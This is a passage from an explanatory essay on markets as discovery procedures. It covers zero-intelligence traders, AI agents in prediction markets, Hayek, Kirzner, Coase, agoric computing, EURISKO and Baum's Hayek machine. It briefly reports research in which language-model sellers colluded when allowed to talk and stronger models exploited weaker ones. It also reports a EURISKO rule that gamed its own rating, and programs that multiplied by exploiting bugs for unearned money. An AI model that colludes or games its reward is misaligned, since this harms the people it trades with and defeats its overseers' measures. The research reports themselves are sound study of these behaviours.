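Sunder still regards the condition as so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from a budget constraint. Gjerstad and Shachat are right that traders have to apply it, but traders only need to know what the good is worth to them and turn down anything worse. People sometimes fail to do even this. Duffy notes that subjects in some auctions bid more than their own value, and that bankruptcies would be hard to explain if firms never made unprofitable trades. In real markets, as in Alchian's account, bankruptcy removes firms that keep trading at a loss, but only after they have made the bad trades.

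The result also depends on a rule that Gode and Sunder described as a simplification. Their market cancelled all outstanding offers after every trade, so every remaining trader could make a new random offer. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, ran 500 simulations with 200 traders each. Average efficiency was 91 per cent when the market cancelled all offers after each trade, but 50 per cent when offers stayed in place. Even the best run without cancellation was less efficient than the worst run with it. Almost all the loss came from missed trades.

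In the version without cancellation, each trader made only one offer per session, so the experiment shows mainly that random traders need several chances. LiCalzi and colleagues found that cancelling offers after only some trades worked about as well as cancelling them after every trade. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2008) found that learning greatly improved efficiency when offers stayed in place, but slightly reduced it when the market cancelled them. A little intelligence, such as lowering a price that nobody accepts, can therefore make up for a less helpful market rule.

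In some markets people do much better than random traders. Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox gave sellers a large fixed cost that they paid only if they entered the market. People did worse than in an ordinary double auction, but random traders did worse still. Paul Brewer and colleagues replaced every unit as soon as somebody traded it, so the range of possible prices never narrowed. People still found the competitive price, but random traders did not.

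### Learning from other people's trades

In all of these experiments, each trader's private information concerned only their own costs or tastes. Traders in a financial market often hold different clues about the same thing, such as a company's future profits. To combine the clues, they have to infer what others know from their trades.

Human traders only partly combine their information in prices. In a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, prices combined the traders' information in some markets but not in others. In a 2021 analysis of 664 experimental markets, Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

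Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether AI language models can do better. Three models traded shares that paid £1 if, for example, a company's profits exceeded a target, and nothing otherwise. The outcome depended on whether sales reached their targets in countries A, B and C, and each country had a 50 per cent chance of reaching its target.

The traders buy from and sell to an automatic dealer, which sets the price of a yes share from the numbers of yes and no shares it has sold, *y* and *n*:

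price = e^(0.01*y*) / (e^(0.01*y*) + e^(0.01*n*)).

If the price starts at 0.50, a trader who thinks yes has a 75 per cent chance will buy about 110 shares, for £69 in total. This raises the price to 0.75, and any further share would cost more than the trader expects to get back. A trader who cares only about the current round therefore moves the price to their own estimate of the probability.

Three traders, Ana, Ben and Carla, trade in that order. In the easy version, each knows whether one of three countries (A, B and C respectively) reached its target, and the answer is yes if at least two did. All three did. Ana knows that A succeeded, so the answer is yes if either of the others did too, and she moves the price to 0.75. She would have moved it to 0.25 if A had missed its target, so Ben can tell that A succeeded. He knows that B succeeded too, so he moves the price to 1. The medium and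 hard versions require all three countries to succeed. In the medium version C misses its target, so Carla knows from her own information that the answer is no.

In the very hard version, Ana knows about B and C, Ben about A and C, and Carla about A and B. The answer is yes only if exactly two countries succeed. All three do, so the answer is no. Ana can't tell whether A succeeded, so she leaves the price at 0.50. The others can infer that at least one of B and C succeeded, because if both had failed, Ana would have known that the answer was no. Ben can't tell whether B succeeded, so he leaves the price alone too. Carla can then reason that if C had failed, Ben would have known it, concluded from Ana's price that B had succeeded, and moved the price to 1 because exactly two countries had succeeded. He did not, so C must have succeeded, and Carla should move the price to 0.

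In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In April he ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the most capable models then available. The table shows the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the right answer.

| Version | Four most capable teams, January | April teams |
|---|---|---|
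| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard version, greater capability only changed how the markets failed. Across all the January teams, 30 per cent of markets ended with a price close to the wrong answer and 38 per cent with a price near 0.50, which gives no information. With the newer models in April, these figures were 10 and 66 per cent.

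A theorem by Michael Ostrovsky shows that fully rational traders would have found the answer in all four versions, so the rules of the market do not explain the failures. Experiments with people suggest that most can manage only about two steps of reasoning about what others know, and Galanis concludes that the models have a similar limit. The very hard version is based on a well-known logic puzzle. The models could describe the puzzle when he asked them about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it while trading. More capable models have appeared since April, so the results may already be out of date.

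Allowing the models to post public comments made no detectable difference, even though honest statements from all three would have revealed the answer. Traders who share what they know early give up a chance to profit from it, and the models' public comments were on average less than half as long as their private notes. Information also goes unused if traders who have it do not trade. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), cautious AI agents kept most or all of their money out of the market, so the researchers removed those agents.

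### When traders are clever enough to cooperate

More intelligence can also make a market less competitive. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated double auctions in which neighbours sell each other electricity. At first, language models traded more energy than random bidders or a simple learning program, because they did not need to try out prices first. But the sellers learned to exploit the buyers' alternatives, and prices rose above the predicted equilibrium and did not settle. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language models acting as sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to one another. Random traders cannot collude, so high efficiency with them does not show that a market will stay competitive when traders can plan together.

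Results are mixed for asset markets, where traders may push prices far above what an asset is worth. Galanis cites one study in which language models kept prices near the asset's true value, whereas people in the same experiment regularly create bubbles. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), groups of six models forecast prices over 50 rounds. Some groups settled on the true value and others produced bubbles, and the more advanced models took advantage of the weaker ones.

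Traders can allocate existing goods with very little intelligence if they know what the goods are worth to them and the market's rules are good. But none of the traders in these experiments, human or artificial, could invent a good. The efficiency figures also depend on the experimenter knowing every cost and value, which is how we know the best possible gain in the cake market was 15. Nobody has such a figure for products that do not exist yet, and Hayek argued in 1968 that the merits of competition cannot be tested in the cases where they matter.

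## Hayek's discovery procedure and the purposes of firms, from 1968

Hayek gave the lecture for an economics institute at the University of Kiel. He based his argument on contests such as races, examinations and poetry competitions, which nobody would hold if they already knew who would win. He thought competition among firms was likewise worthwhile only because people don't know the facts that will decide the outcome. Textbooks assumed that everyone already knew the products, costs and tastes. If that were so, he said, competition would be a wasteful way of reaching a result that anybody could work out.

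### A contest with an unknown winner

Suppose nine bakers each spend €2,000 developing a new loaf, and each loaf is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to €100,000 to the town. On average, the best of *n* such loaves is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) of the maximum, so the best of nine is worth €90,000, or €72,000 after all nine bakers' costs. Developing only the best loaf would leave €88,000, but that would require knowing in advance which one it was. Developing one loaf chosen at random would leave €48,000 on average.

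The €16,000 spent on the eight losing loaves is therefore a bargain compared with a single guess, although perfect knowledge would have made it unnecessary. Hayek insisted on comparing markets with methods that people could actually use, such as letting the authorities decide who may make a product. He admitted that competition uses a lot of resources, and that people could produce more if somebody entered into one computer everything that anyone knew or could find out. But nobody knows how to do that. Such a computer would also need to hold facts that nobody had found out yet, whereas the one Lange described in 1967 only had to solve equations that somebody had supplied.

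A single owner could pay for nine loaves too, but Hayek argued that an organisation can use only its managers' knowledge.

Since nobody knows the result of a competition beforehand, it has to disappoint some of the people in it. If three bakers each plan to sell 300 rye loaves in a town that buys 600, their plans can't all succeed. Bakers left with unsold loaves will bake fewer or try something else, and the plans will then fit together better. Hayek called this negative feedback, the principle behind a thermostat. Protecting every baker from disappointment would remove the correction. He also thought that people misunderstood incentives, and that prices mainly show people what to work on rather than make them work harder.

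Hayek also concluded that an economist can tell how many facts competition misses only by already knowing all the facts, in which case the answer is of little interest. He thought science was in the same position, since people trust its methods only because they have worked better than others. But scientists look for general laws, whose worth can become clear over a long time, whereas much of what competition finds is temporary, such as higher demand for rye on one street this winter.

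Schmidtchen and Kirstein argue in *Wettbewerb als Entdeckungsverfahren* that Hayek's theory can be tested. They say economists can predict the pattern of a market's results, if not the particular ones, and they describe a double auction for the classroom. Hayek accepted predictions of patterns in his 1968 lecture, so the remaining disagreement is about what a laboratory market proves. I think Hayek underestimated such markets.

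If a double auction finds the competitive price whenever the experimenter knows that price, it will probably also find it when nobody does, just as people trust a thermometer at unknown temperatures after checking it in melting ice and boiling water. This argument applies only to allocation. An experimenter can hide a best recipe in a computer game and see whether players find it, but the game then contains every possible recipe from the start.

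The only real test Hayek allowed was whether societies that rely on competition discover more than societies that don't. He thought history clearly showed that they do, but he gave no data. The comparison is difficult because societies also differ in schooling, law and natural resources. Growth rates can mislead too, as he pointed out, because a country that has suppressed competition for decades can grow quickly once it stops. Fast growth may therefore reflect bad past policies more than good current ones.

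The lecture also leaves out much of what "discovery" suggests. Hayek said that he would not examine how competition improves technology, and he mostly discussed economies that know their techniques and have to keep adjusting to small changes. He comes closest to discussing innovation when he remarks that a few people who try new methods force everyone else to copy them. Pedro Bento supplied some of the missing theory in a 2014 model, which the Mises Institute discusses. Firms in the model don't know which direction of research is best, so when there are more firms, they try more directions and the best one they find is better. An industry can therefore improve faster with more competitors even if each of them does less research.

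### An order with no ends of its own

Hayek thought the word "economy" misled people about markets. In the strict sense, an economy is an arrangement in which somebody uses the available means to serve a single ranking of ends. For example, a household with €50 left at the end of the month is an economy if it ranks medicine above the cinema. A market contains many such economies but has no ranking of its own. Hayek called it a "catallaxy" and regarded it as a spontaneous order, a pattern that arises from many separate plans without anyone designing it or setting its goal.

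Hayek accepted that a market may therefore supply birthday cakes for one family's dog while another family goes short of bread, because nothing in it puts the more important need first. He thought this was one of the main reasons people rebel against markets, and that socialists wanted to turn the catallaxy into a true economy. In return, he argued, a market can use what all its participants know and lets them pursue ends that differ or even conflict.

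Without a common ranking, nobody can add up the value of what a market produces. This affects the efficiency figures from laboratory markets, which add up gains in money. In the cake market, the customer willing to pay €10 counted for more than the one willing to pay €4, who may have been just as hungry but poorer. An efficiency of 99 per cent means that the traders captured nearly all the gains that money can measure, but it does not show whose needs mattered most. Hayek preferred to say that a market improves a randomly chosen person's chances of achieving their own aims, but he did not explain how to measure that improvement.

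A market order forms a pattern without a plan, as does the gravel at the edge of a road, but unlike the stones, every buyer and seller has aims. People can also deliberately choose the rules of property and contract to improve everyone's chances, as Hayek wanted them to.

### Noticing what others have missed

Someone has to act on the errors that competition reveals, and Israel Kirzner, an economist in the tradition of Mises, gave this role to the entrepreneur in his 1973 book *Competition and Entrepreneurship*. He restated the theory and answered his critics in a later article, *Creativity and/or Alertness* (Kirzner, 1999).

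Some traders are too optimistic. They hold out for a price that nobody will pay and go home with unsold goods. Others are too pessimistic and pay more than they need to because they don't know about a cheaper seller. The second error leaves the same good on sale at two prices. Suppose a loaf costs €2 on one street and €2.60 on another, and carrying it across town costs 10 cents. Anyone who notices can earn up to 50 cents a loaf, and as more people join in, the gap shrinks to the cost of carrying.

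Kirzner called the ability to notice such price gaps "alertness". It differs from ordinary research because people can't budget for finding something they don't know exists. Production involves the same kind of gap, spread over time. A baker who spends €2.50 on ingredients and labour for an olive loaf that will sell for €4 has noticed that today's input prices are too low given tomorrow's price for the loaf.

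According to Econlib, Schumpeter and Kirzner agree that the entrepreneur as such supplies no labour or materials, only the decision about how to use them. But Schumpeter's entrepreneur upsets a settled market by introducing something new, while Kirzner's moves an unsettled market closer to equilibrium by correcting people's earlier mistakes.

Critics replied that the car ruined the makers of horse-drawn carriages, which did not seem to bring people's plans into agreement. Kirzner answered that the carriage trade had only seemed settled. The means of making something better already existed, so investors in carriages had made their mistake before the first car appeared. He compared the car makers to a doctor who finds a heart condition in a patient who feels well, since the diagnosis does not cause the condition.

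The answer depends heavily on hindsight. If a market is in error whenever a better product is possible, then every market is always in error, because somebody will eventually invent something better. Kirzner saw this difficulty as early as 1963 and granted that this was not the usual use of the word "equilibrium". His narrower point, that the car makers were responding to a chance of profit the market already offered, still holds.

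Kirzner also conceded more to Schumpeter than his 1973 book suggests. He accepted that when production takes years, an entrepreneur may have to make the future as well as foresee it, which requires boldness and imagination. But he maintained that people need these qualities only in order to be alert, much as an employee may need to be obedient even though selling one's labour is not the same as obedience. In his view, someone who imagines an innovation but lacks the nerve to try it has not really seen the opportunity. This makes the theory hard to test, since anyone who fails to act counts as not having noticed.

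### When information costs money

Alertness is free, but much useful information is not. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this limits what prices can reveal. If prices reflected everything research could find, nobody would profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody did research, prices would not reflect what it could find, and it would become profitable again.

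In their model, a share's return has one part that research can reveal and another that nobody can know. The variance of the first part divided by the variance of the second is *n*. Research costs *c*, and *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk. The price also moves for other reasons, such as owners selling because they need cash, so traders can't read the researchers' findings exactly from it. *R* is the proportion of the researchable variation that the price reveals.

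A trader who does the research faces only the unknowable part of the risk, which we can count as 1. A trader who just looks at the price faces 1 + *n*(1 − *R*). Traders keep switching to whichever choice is better until neither is, which in the model happens when

e^(2*ac*) = 1 + *n*(1 − *R*), so that 1 − *R* = (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*.

If the two parts vary equally, *n* is 1. If *ac* is also 0.1, then 1 − *R* is about 0.22, so the price reveals about 78 per cent of what research could find. Halving the cost of research raises this to about 89 per cent, and it reaches 100 per cent only if research is free.

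This result undermines the theory that prices reflect all information, which Hayek never held. In his example, the price of tin did not reveal why tin was scarce, and he said in 1968 that a true equilibrium never exists. People can profit from looking for errors in prices because some errors remain. But the result does qualify Kirzner's account, in which price gaps close as people notice them, because some gaps stay open permanently where noticing them is expensive.

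### Who pays for discovery

Witt objects that Hayek ignored the damage that innovation does to blameless competitors. Hayek thought demands for "social justice" in practice meant protecting certain groups from a fall in their accustomed position. Witt suggests that many voters support unemployment pay and similar transfers because they don't know whether they will be the next to lose, and nobody sells insurance against other people's future inventions.

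Other damage falls on people outside the trade. Chlorofluorocarbons were cheap and convenient gases for refrigerators and spray cans, and they had been in wide use for years before scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. Witt points out that governments cannot tax or prohibit a harm that nobody has predicted. Hayek's principles don't settle what to do about this, since an innovator's freedom to try something new conflicts with other people's freedom from harm.

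Hayek partly answered the first point. He never denied that competition hurts people, and called it a kind of impersonal coercion. Witt notes that Hayek also supported a guaranteed minimum for those who could not earn a living. On the second point, a defender can rightly say that stopping every uncertain innovation would cause equally invisible losses, and that governments did eventually ban the gases. But the damage to the ozone layer will take decades to repair, and the customers who tested the spray cans by buying them had no way to detect it.

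In *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi support Hayek's criticism of equilibrium theory but deny that it justifies the largely unregulated markets he favored. An order that nobody designed can still be bad. For instance, traders may buy shares or houses mainly because they expect others to pay more later, and the price is then a poor guide to what the asset is worth.

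Liberty Fund (2017) published a reply under the heading "The Nirvana Fallacy", the mistake of rejecting something real because it falls short of an ideal. Hayek similarly held that markets should be compared only with available alternatives. But regulated markets exist in many countries, so they are available alternatives too. His rule therefore can't settle in advance whether more or less regulation is better, and people have to compare particular cases.

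### Planning inside firms

Hayek's contrast between an economy and a market order puts firms on the side of economies, since they have owners, managers and budgets, and they plan. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. A worker moves to another department because somebody tells them to, not because the price of labour has risen there. Coase quoted the economist D. H. Robertson, who called firms "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation.

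Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using prices has a cost. Buyers have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each piece of work. A long contract is also hard to write in detail, because the buyer does not yet know what they will want. An employment contract avoids this because the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details later.

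Organising work inside a firm has costs too, and they rise as the owner divides their attention among more tasks. Suppose buying a task from outside costs a bakery €12 in searching and haggling, on top of the price of the work. Running one task in-house costs €2 of the owner's time, and each further task costs €2 more than the last. The sixth costs €12, so the bakery will do six tasks itself, perhaps including deliveries and accounts, and buy in the rest. If the telephone halves the cost of managing, the bakery will do twelve tasks itself. If it also halves the cost of dealing with outsiders, the number returns to six. Coase noted that most inventions change both costs, which is why Brynjolfsson and Hitzig could expect AI to centralise business while Goldfarb thought it might do the opposite.

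Coase remarked that under competition there is an "optimum" amount of planning. State planners impose their plans on an industry, whereas a firm has to organise work more cheaply than the market or its rivals could. He recognised exceptions, such as a sales tax, which falls on purchases between firms but not on work inside them and so makes firms larger even if they are no better at organising. He also considered Frank Knight's rival theory that firms arise because people with better judgement guarantee others a wage and in return direct their work. Coase objected that such people can sell their judgement as advice, and that one can imagine a system in which businesses bought all their knowledge as needed.

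Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, argued that rich countries have organisational economies rather than market economies. He imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them (reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs*, 2020). The visitor would report "large green areas interconnected by red lines" and be surprised to hear people call this a market economy. Most people in such an economy are employees, who either don't trade at all or trade on behalf of their employer.

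Simon thought that economists who explained firms through contracts and incentives alone had missed authority, coordination and identification, in which employees adopt the organisation's goals as their own. In *What Simon Says*, an introduction to the article, Naidu stresses that organisations also allocate power and manage people's expectations. Simon also pointed out that prices are not the only signals between firms. If a supermarket orders 500 loaves instead of 400, the bakery learns that demand is up, even though the price is the same.

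The picture fits rich countries best. Conversable Economist cites International Labour Organization figures that about 60 per cent of the world's workers, and around 90 per cent in low-income countries, have informal jobs, without a regular employer or formal protection. Simon's map also shows where people work but not how many separate ideas they are trying, so a company with 100,000 employees may cover a huge green area and still be only one competitor.

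Firms also face the problem that Hayek raised against planners. A manager doesn't know everything the staff know, and the staff may have reasons not to share it. But Hayek went too far in claiming that only the managers' knowledge counts in an organisation. An employee who cares about the bakery will mention that customers keep asking for rye, even if nobody has offered to pay for the information. Employees can also identify with the wrong goal, as in Simon's example of two playground agencies that each fell back on their own department's aims.

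### Where purpose is needed

A market order needs no purpose of its own, for either allocation or innovation, but the firms and people in it do need purposes. Discussions of whether markets need purpose easily confuse the two. Every baker in a town might want to be its only baker, and their efforts to achieve this would still keep bread cheap, which none of them wanted. The low price depends on the bakers pursuing their own aims, even though the market as a whole has none.

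Markets can allocate goods even when the people trading have very little purpose. Gode and Sunder's random traders did not try to earn anything and only had to refuse trades at a loss. But someone had to decide what a unit was worth to each trader, and in that experiment the experimenters did. Allocation depends even less on the purposes of firms, since individuals could in principle contract with one another for every task. If Coase is right, firms' plans make allocation cheaper, but it would be possible without them.

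For innovation, purpose matters much more, because there are so many things to try. Suppose a new bread has ten ingredients, each of which can go in at any of five amounts. That allows 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, recipes. A baker who tried one a day in random order, without repeats, would need over 13,000 years on average to find the best. A baker who understood dough well enough to rule out three of the five amounts for each ingredient would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, recipes left, and would need about a year and five months on average. Both bakers need someone to judge the loaves, so the customers' wants are as necessary as the baker's skill.

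Firms can innovate by blind trial, as Alchian's do when they copy others imperfectly, and selection will then spread the innovation. Innovation does not require purpose, but without purpose most innovations would take too long to be worth waiting for.

Whether the purpose has to belong to a firm depends on the innovation. One person can develop an olive loaf, but a new airliner takes thousands of people working for years before anyone earns money from it, and somebody has to keep them working towards the same end. Coase's argument about contracts is especially strong here, because nobody can specify in a contract an idea that nobody has had yet, and this favours hiring researchers over buying results. Winter's fried chicken sellers, however, already had a recipe and needed a firm only to sell it.

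The firms in Nelson and Winter's model innovated with almost no purpose, but they existed only in a computer simulation, in which Nelson and Winter had decided what counted as more productive.

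## Markets built inside computers, 1988 to 2000

Nelson and Winter's simulated firms sold an imaginary product. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs doing real work should trade with one another. They called this an "agoric" system, after the Greek word for a marketplace.

### Programs that pay rent

An operating system decides which program uses the processor next and how much memory each one gets. Miller and Drexler compared it to a central planner. One common method gives every running process an equal turn, so three processes get a third of the time each. If one of them splits into four processes, those four together get four of every six turns, although their work is no more urgent than before.

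In an agoric system, the owners of processor time and memory charge for their use. A program adds these charges to the price of its own service, perhaps with a royalty for its author, and the person using the software pays the final bill. If that person also owns the machine, the money comes back to them, but the prices still carry information.

A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), worked out the details. When processor time is sold by auction, a program needs the processor in order to change its bid, so a program that bid too little would wait forever. Drexler and Miller's solution was an "escalator" that raises bids automatically. Suppose two programs keep bidding 6 cents and 4 cents for each slice of time, and a backup program enters at zero on an escalator that rises by a cent a second. After six seconds its bid passes 6 cents and it runs. It pays the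 second-highest bid, 6 cents. Since a program's own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, it gains nothing by bidding less than the time is worth to it.

Programs rent memory using the fees they collect from the programs that use them, and the landlord deletes any that can't pay. This also clears out abandoned software that is otherwise hard to detect. For example, programs on several companies' machines may form a ring in which each is used only by the one before it. Each program appears useful when its machine is considered alone, but the ring has no outside income, so its programs eventually run out of money for rent and are deleted.

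Prices also help a program choose between methods. If an answer costs 2 cents to compute and ten requests for it arrive every hour, keeping it in memory is worth up to 20 cents an hour. If the rent for that memory rises to 25 cents an hour, the program should discard the answer and recompute it for each request. It can make this choice without information about which other program would use the memory, just as Hayek's users of tin did not need to know about the mine.

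Miller and Drexler took much of this from Hayek and quoted him often. They argued that knowledge of what each program needs is dispersed among thousands of programmers, and that no general rule in an operating system could use it. They repeated his 1968 point that prices mainly show people what to do, and added that the aim was not to make software work harder. They also borrowed his argument that people use their knowledge best when the law guarantees them a range of decisions to make for themselves. Programmers had by then learned to prevent errors by stopping one part of a program from altering the data inside another, and Miller and Drexler thought this amounted to reinventing property rights.

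Mark Miller and Eric Drexler agreed with Coase that trading has costs. For very small programs, keeping accounts would cost more than trading gained, so they expected such programs to group together into something like firms. As evidence that simple programs could trade, they cited Vernon Smith's laboratory markets and Spencer Star's double auctions among programs with simple decision rules. Gode and Sunder's even simpler random traders came five years later, in 1993.

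### Market rules and biological rules

Programs that compete for resources might evolve as animals do, but Miller and Drexler thought nature would be a bad model to copy. Their *Comparative Ecology* (1988) examined which behaviour succeeds under a given set of rules. Animals can take what they need by force, so predators evolve better teeth, prey evolve better armour, and both put much of their effort into defeating each other. Even trees use a lot of energy growing trunks, mainly to avoid each other's shade, when a low carpet of plants could catch the same light.

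If the rules make theft impossible, a program can get what it needs from others only by offering something in return. Sellers therefore look for buyers, unlike prey, which hides from predators. Human societies enforce rules against theft by catching some of the people who break them, but a computer can make breaking them impossible. Fraud would still be possible, because no simple rule can detect every broken promise. Miller and Drexler therefore expected the successful programs to be "productive and wary", checking what they buy and relying on reputations. They also admitted that monopolies, slumps and public goods, which benefit even those who don't pay for them, might cause trouble.

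The comparison favours markets partly because it compares an idealised market with real nature. It also assumes more purpose than Darwinian evolution does. People would write many of the programs, and investors could support one that lost money at first if they expected it to do well later. Alchian's grasshopper, by contrast, can't plan to climb down from its rock to reach a higher one.

Their best evidence came from EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat in which rules of thumb created and rated other rules. Highly rated rules received more computing time. One rule reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as a creator of other rules that had done well. Lenat limited such parasitic rules by making some of the rating rules unchangeable, but this also prevented those rating rules from improving.

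Miller and Drexler proposed paying rules in a currency that the rules could pass on but not create. A group of rules that rewarded only one another would still have to pay for processor time, and would go broke unless someone outside the group paid for its services. The money would originally come from a user or funder who paid only for final results. The rules could then evaluate one another freely, because their evaluations could not create money.

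### The bucket brigade

Selection by profit requires a way to divide the profit among the steps that led to it. When there are a hundred steps, it is hard to tell which ones deserve the credit. A chess player who is checkmated, for example, usually made the fatal mistake many moves earlier.

In the 1980s the American computer scientist John Holland addressed this problem with payments between rules. His "classifier systems" contain many if-then rules, each with a number called its strength. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, describes a simplified version. Every rule that fits the current situation bids a fixed fraction *b* of its strength. The system picks one at random, with a probability proportional to its bid. The winner acts and pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it, so money moves back along the chain like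 buckets along a line of people at a fire. Holland called this the bucket brigade. A rule's strength, *S*, changes each time it acts to

*S* − *bS* + *bS*′,

where *S*′ is the strength of the rule that acts next. The last rule receives *b* times the reward instead.

Suppose that two rules always act one after the other, both start with a strength of 100, *b* is 0.1 and the reward is 500. In the first round, the second rule pays 10 and receives 50, which raises its strength to 140. The first rule pays 10 and receives 10, so it stays at 100. In the second round, the second rule pays 14 to the first, whose strength rises to 104. If nothing else changes, both strengths approach 500. The first rule gains strength for making the reward possible, although it never receives the reward directly.

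Holland's full system had weaknesses that don't appear in this simple version. Several rules could act at once and share a reward. Suppose three rules share a reward of 12 and get 4 each. A fourth rule joins in and reduces the reward to 10. Each rule now gets 2.5, so selection will favour the fourth rule even though it lowered the total by 2. Baum and Durdanovic, who later built their own system, called this a tragedy of the commons and noted that classifier systems rarely sustained stable chains of more than a few rules. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* adds that Holland's rules did not conserve money, so inflation was possible.

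Picking winners in proportion to their strength also wastes effort. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems* shows this with a choice between two slot machines that pay 3 and 1 on average. A system with one rule for each machine settles at playing the better machine 75 per cent of the time, so it earns 2.5 a turn on average instead of 3.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to remove these weaknesses with a program he called Hayek. He described the first version in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) and a stronger one in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000). Following Miller and Drexler, he wanted everything to have an owner, every trade to be voluntary, and trades to move money without creating or destroying it. Hayek meets the first condition by selling the whole problem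 to one of its component programs at a time, and only the owner may act on the problem or collect a reward.

The machine contains many small programs, each with some money. It works as follows.

1. Each program works out what it would do in the current situation and estimates what the resulting situation would be worth.
2. It bids this estimate or all the money it has, whichever is less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, takes over the problem and acts. It keeps any reward and receives the winning bid of the next auction.
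4. A program with more than ten times the standard starting capital makes a randomly altered copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting capital and later takes about a tenth of the copy's profits.
5. Every program pays a tiny tax on the computing it uses. The machine deletes any program whose money falls below its starting capital, and whatever is left goes to its creator.

An owner can refuse to sell by bidding the most, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. A new program begins with exactly the minimum, so a single loss removes it.

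Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on stacks of coloured blocks. One stack shows a pattern, and a matching set of blocks is jumbled across three other stacks. The machine must rebuild the pattern on one of those three by moving one block at a time, then signal that it has finished. It receives a reward only at the end, equal to the height of the pattern.

In an example with a pattern of ten blocks, one program clears wrong blocks out of the way, a second stacks the right ones, and a third declares the job done. They bid 2, 5 and 8, respectively.

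| Program | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stacks | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Declares | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 8 |

The total profit of 8 is the reward of 10 minus the first bid of 2, which leaves the system because there is no earlier owner to receive it. This holds for a chain of any length, because every other bid is one program's cost and another's income. With bids *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ and a reward of *R*,

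(*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*b*₃ − *b*₂) + (*R* − *b*₃) = *R* − *b*₁.

Programs therefore cannot get rich as a group by trading with one another, as EURISKO's rules could by rating one another, but one program can still gain at another's expense. A rival stacker that did the same work and bid 6 would replace the second program, and the profit from the improvement would shift towards the clearing program. But if the rival's estimate of 6 was too high and it buried the blocks needed next, no program would pay much for the result, and the rival would lose most of its 6.

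### What it learned to do

The machine began with one handwritten program that only created others from random code. New programs cost nothing until one of them earned a reward. The machine started with one-block problems and moved on to larger ones as it improved.

In its best run, the machine solved almost 90 per cent of problems with patterns 200 blocks high in three colours, of which about 10⁹⁵ are possible. Training took about a week on an ordinary computer of the time, after which the machine solved new problems in seconds. Hundreds of programs acted one after another, and all of them depended on a reward that came only at the end.

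Nobody had written these programs or told them to divide the work. More than a thousand survived, and they fell into the three types in the example. Most were stackers, a few were cleaners, and some only declared the job done. Their bids rose with the number of blocks in the right place, plus or minus a constant that depended on the type. Suppose cleaners add 1, stackers subtract 5, and the programs that declare the job done subtract 2. If one block is right and a wrong one lies on top of it, a cleaner bids 2 and no other program can match it. Once the wrong block is gone, a stacker that can complete all ten bids 5. When the stack is complete, a program that declares the job done bids 8. Each type therefore takes its turn without any program controlling the order.

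The 200-block result depended on an instruction, supplied by Baum and Durdanovic, that counts the correct blocks. Without it, the machine learned to approximate the count and solved patterns of about 50 blocks. When they added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, the machine learned to compute the exact count, but it became much slower and after a week could reliably solve only 20 blocks.

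Other learning methods did far worse. A neural network with the same counting instruction reached eight blocks before becoming unstable, and it reached only four without the instruction. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs instead of rewarding their individual parts, reached four or five. These methods also had an easier task, because Baum and Durdanovic signaled when a puzzle was finished. Some planning programs could handle 100 blocks in a simpler version of the puzzle, but they were given the goal from the start and searched for a solution to each puzzle separately.

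### Breaking the rules on purpose

Baum and Durdanovic also changed the market rules. When they chose each winner with probability proportional to its bid, as in Grefenstette's version of the bucket brigade, the machine never solved more than six blocks, even with the counting instruction, and it made no progress on Rubik's cube. When bugs or deliberate changes let programs get money that had not come from solving problems, the programs that did so multiplied and cooperation on the puzzles stopped. When the tax took out too much money, the economy collapsed into nearly random code.

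They concluded that two rules made the difference: enforcing property rights and ensuring that whatever one program pays, another receives. The experiments with money support this well. The experiment with random winners is harder to interpret because it both broke property rights, by letting an owner lose the problem to a lower bidder, and let worse programs act more often. If the right program won three auctions in four and every wrong winner spoiled the attempt, the chance of getting through 100 auctions would be 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion, so a long chain would almost certainly fail regardless of property rights.

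Within these limits, the Hayek machine is good evidence that a market can discover methods without purposeful participants. Gode and Sunder's random traders only exchanged goods that already existed, whereas the Hayek machine's programs came to contain methods that nobody had supplied. But Baum and Durdanovic supplied a purpose from outside by choosing the puzzle, the reward, the programming language and the order of the lessons. All the money came from a single reward for a single goal, so in Hayek's terms the machine is an economy rather than a market order.

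### Where it got stuck

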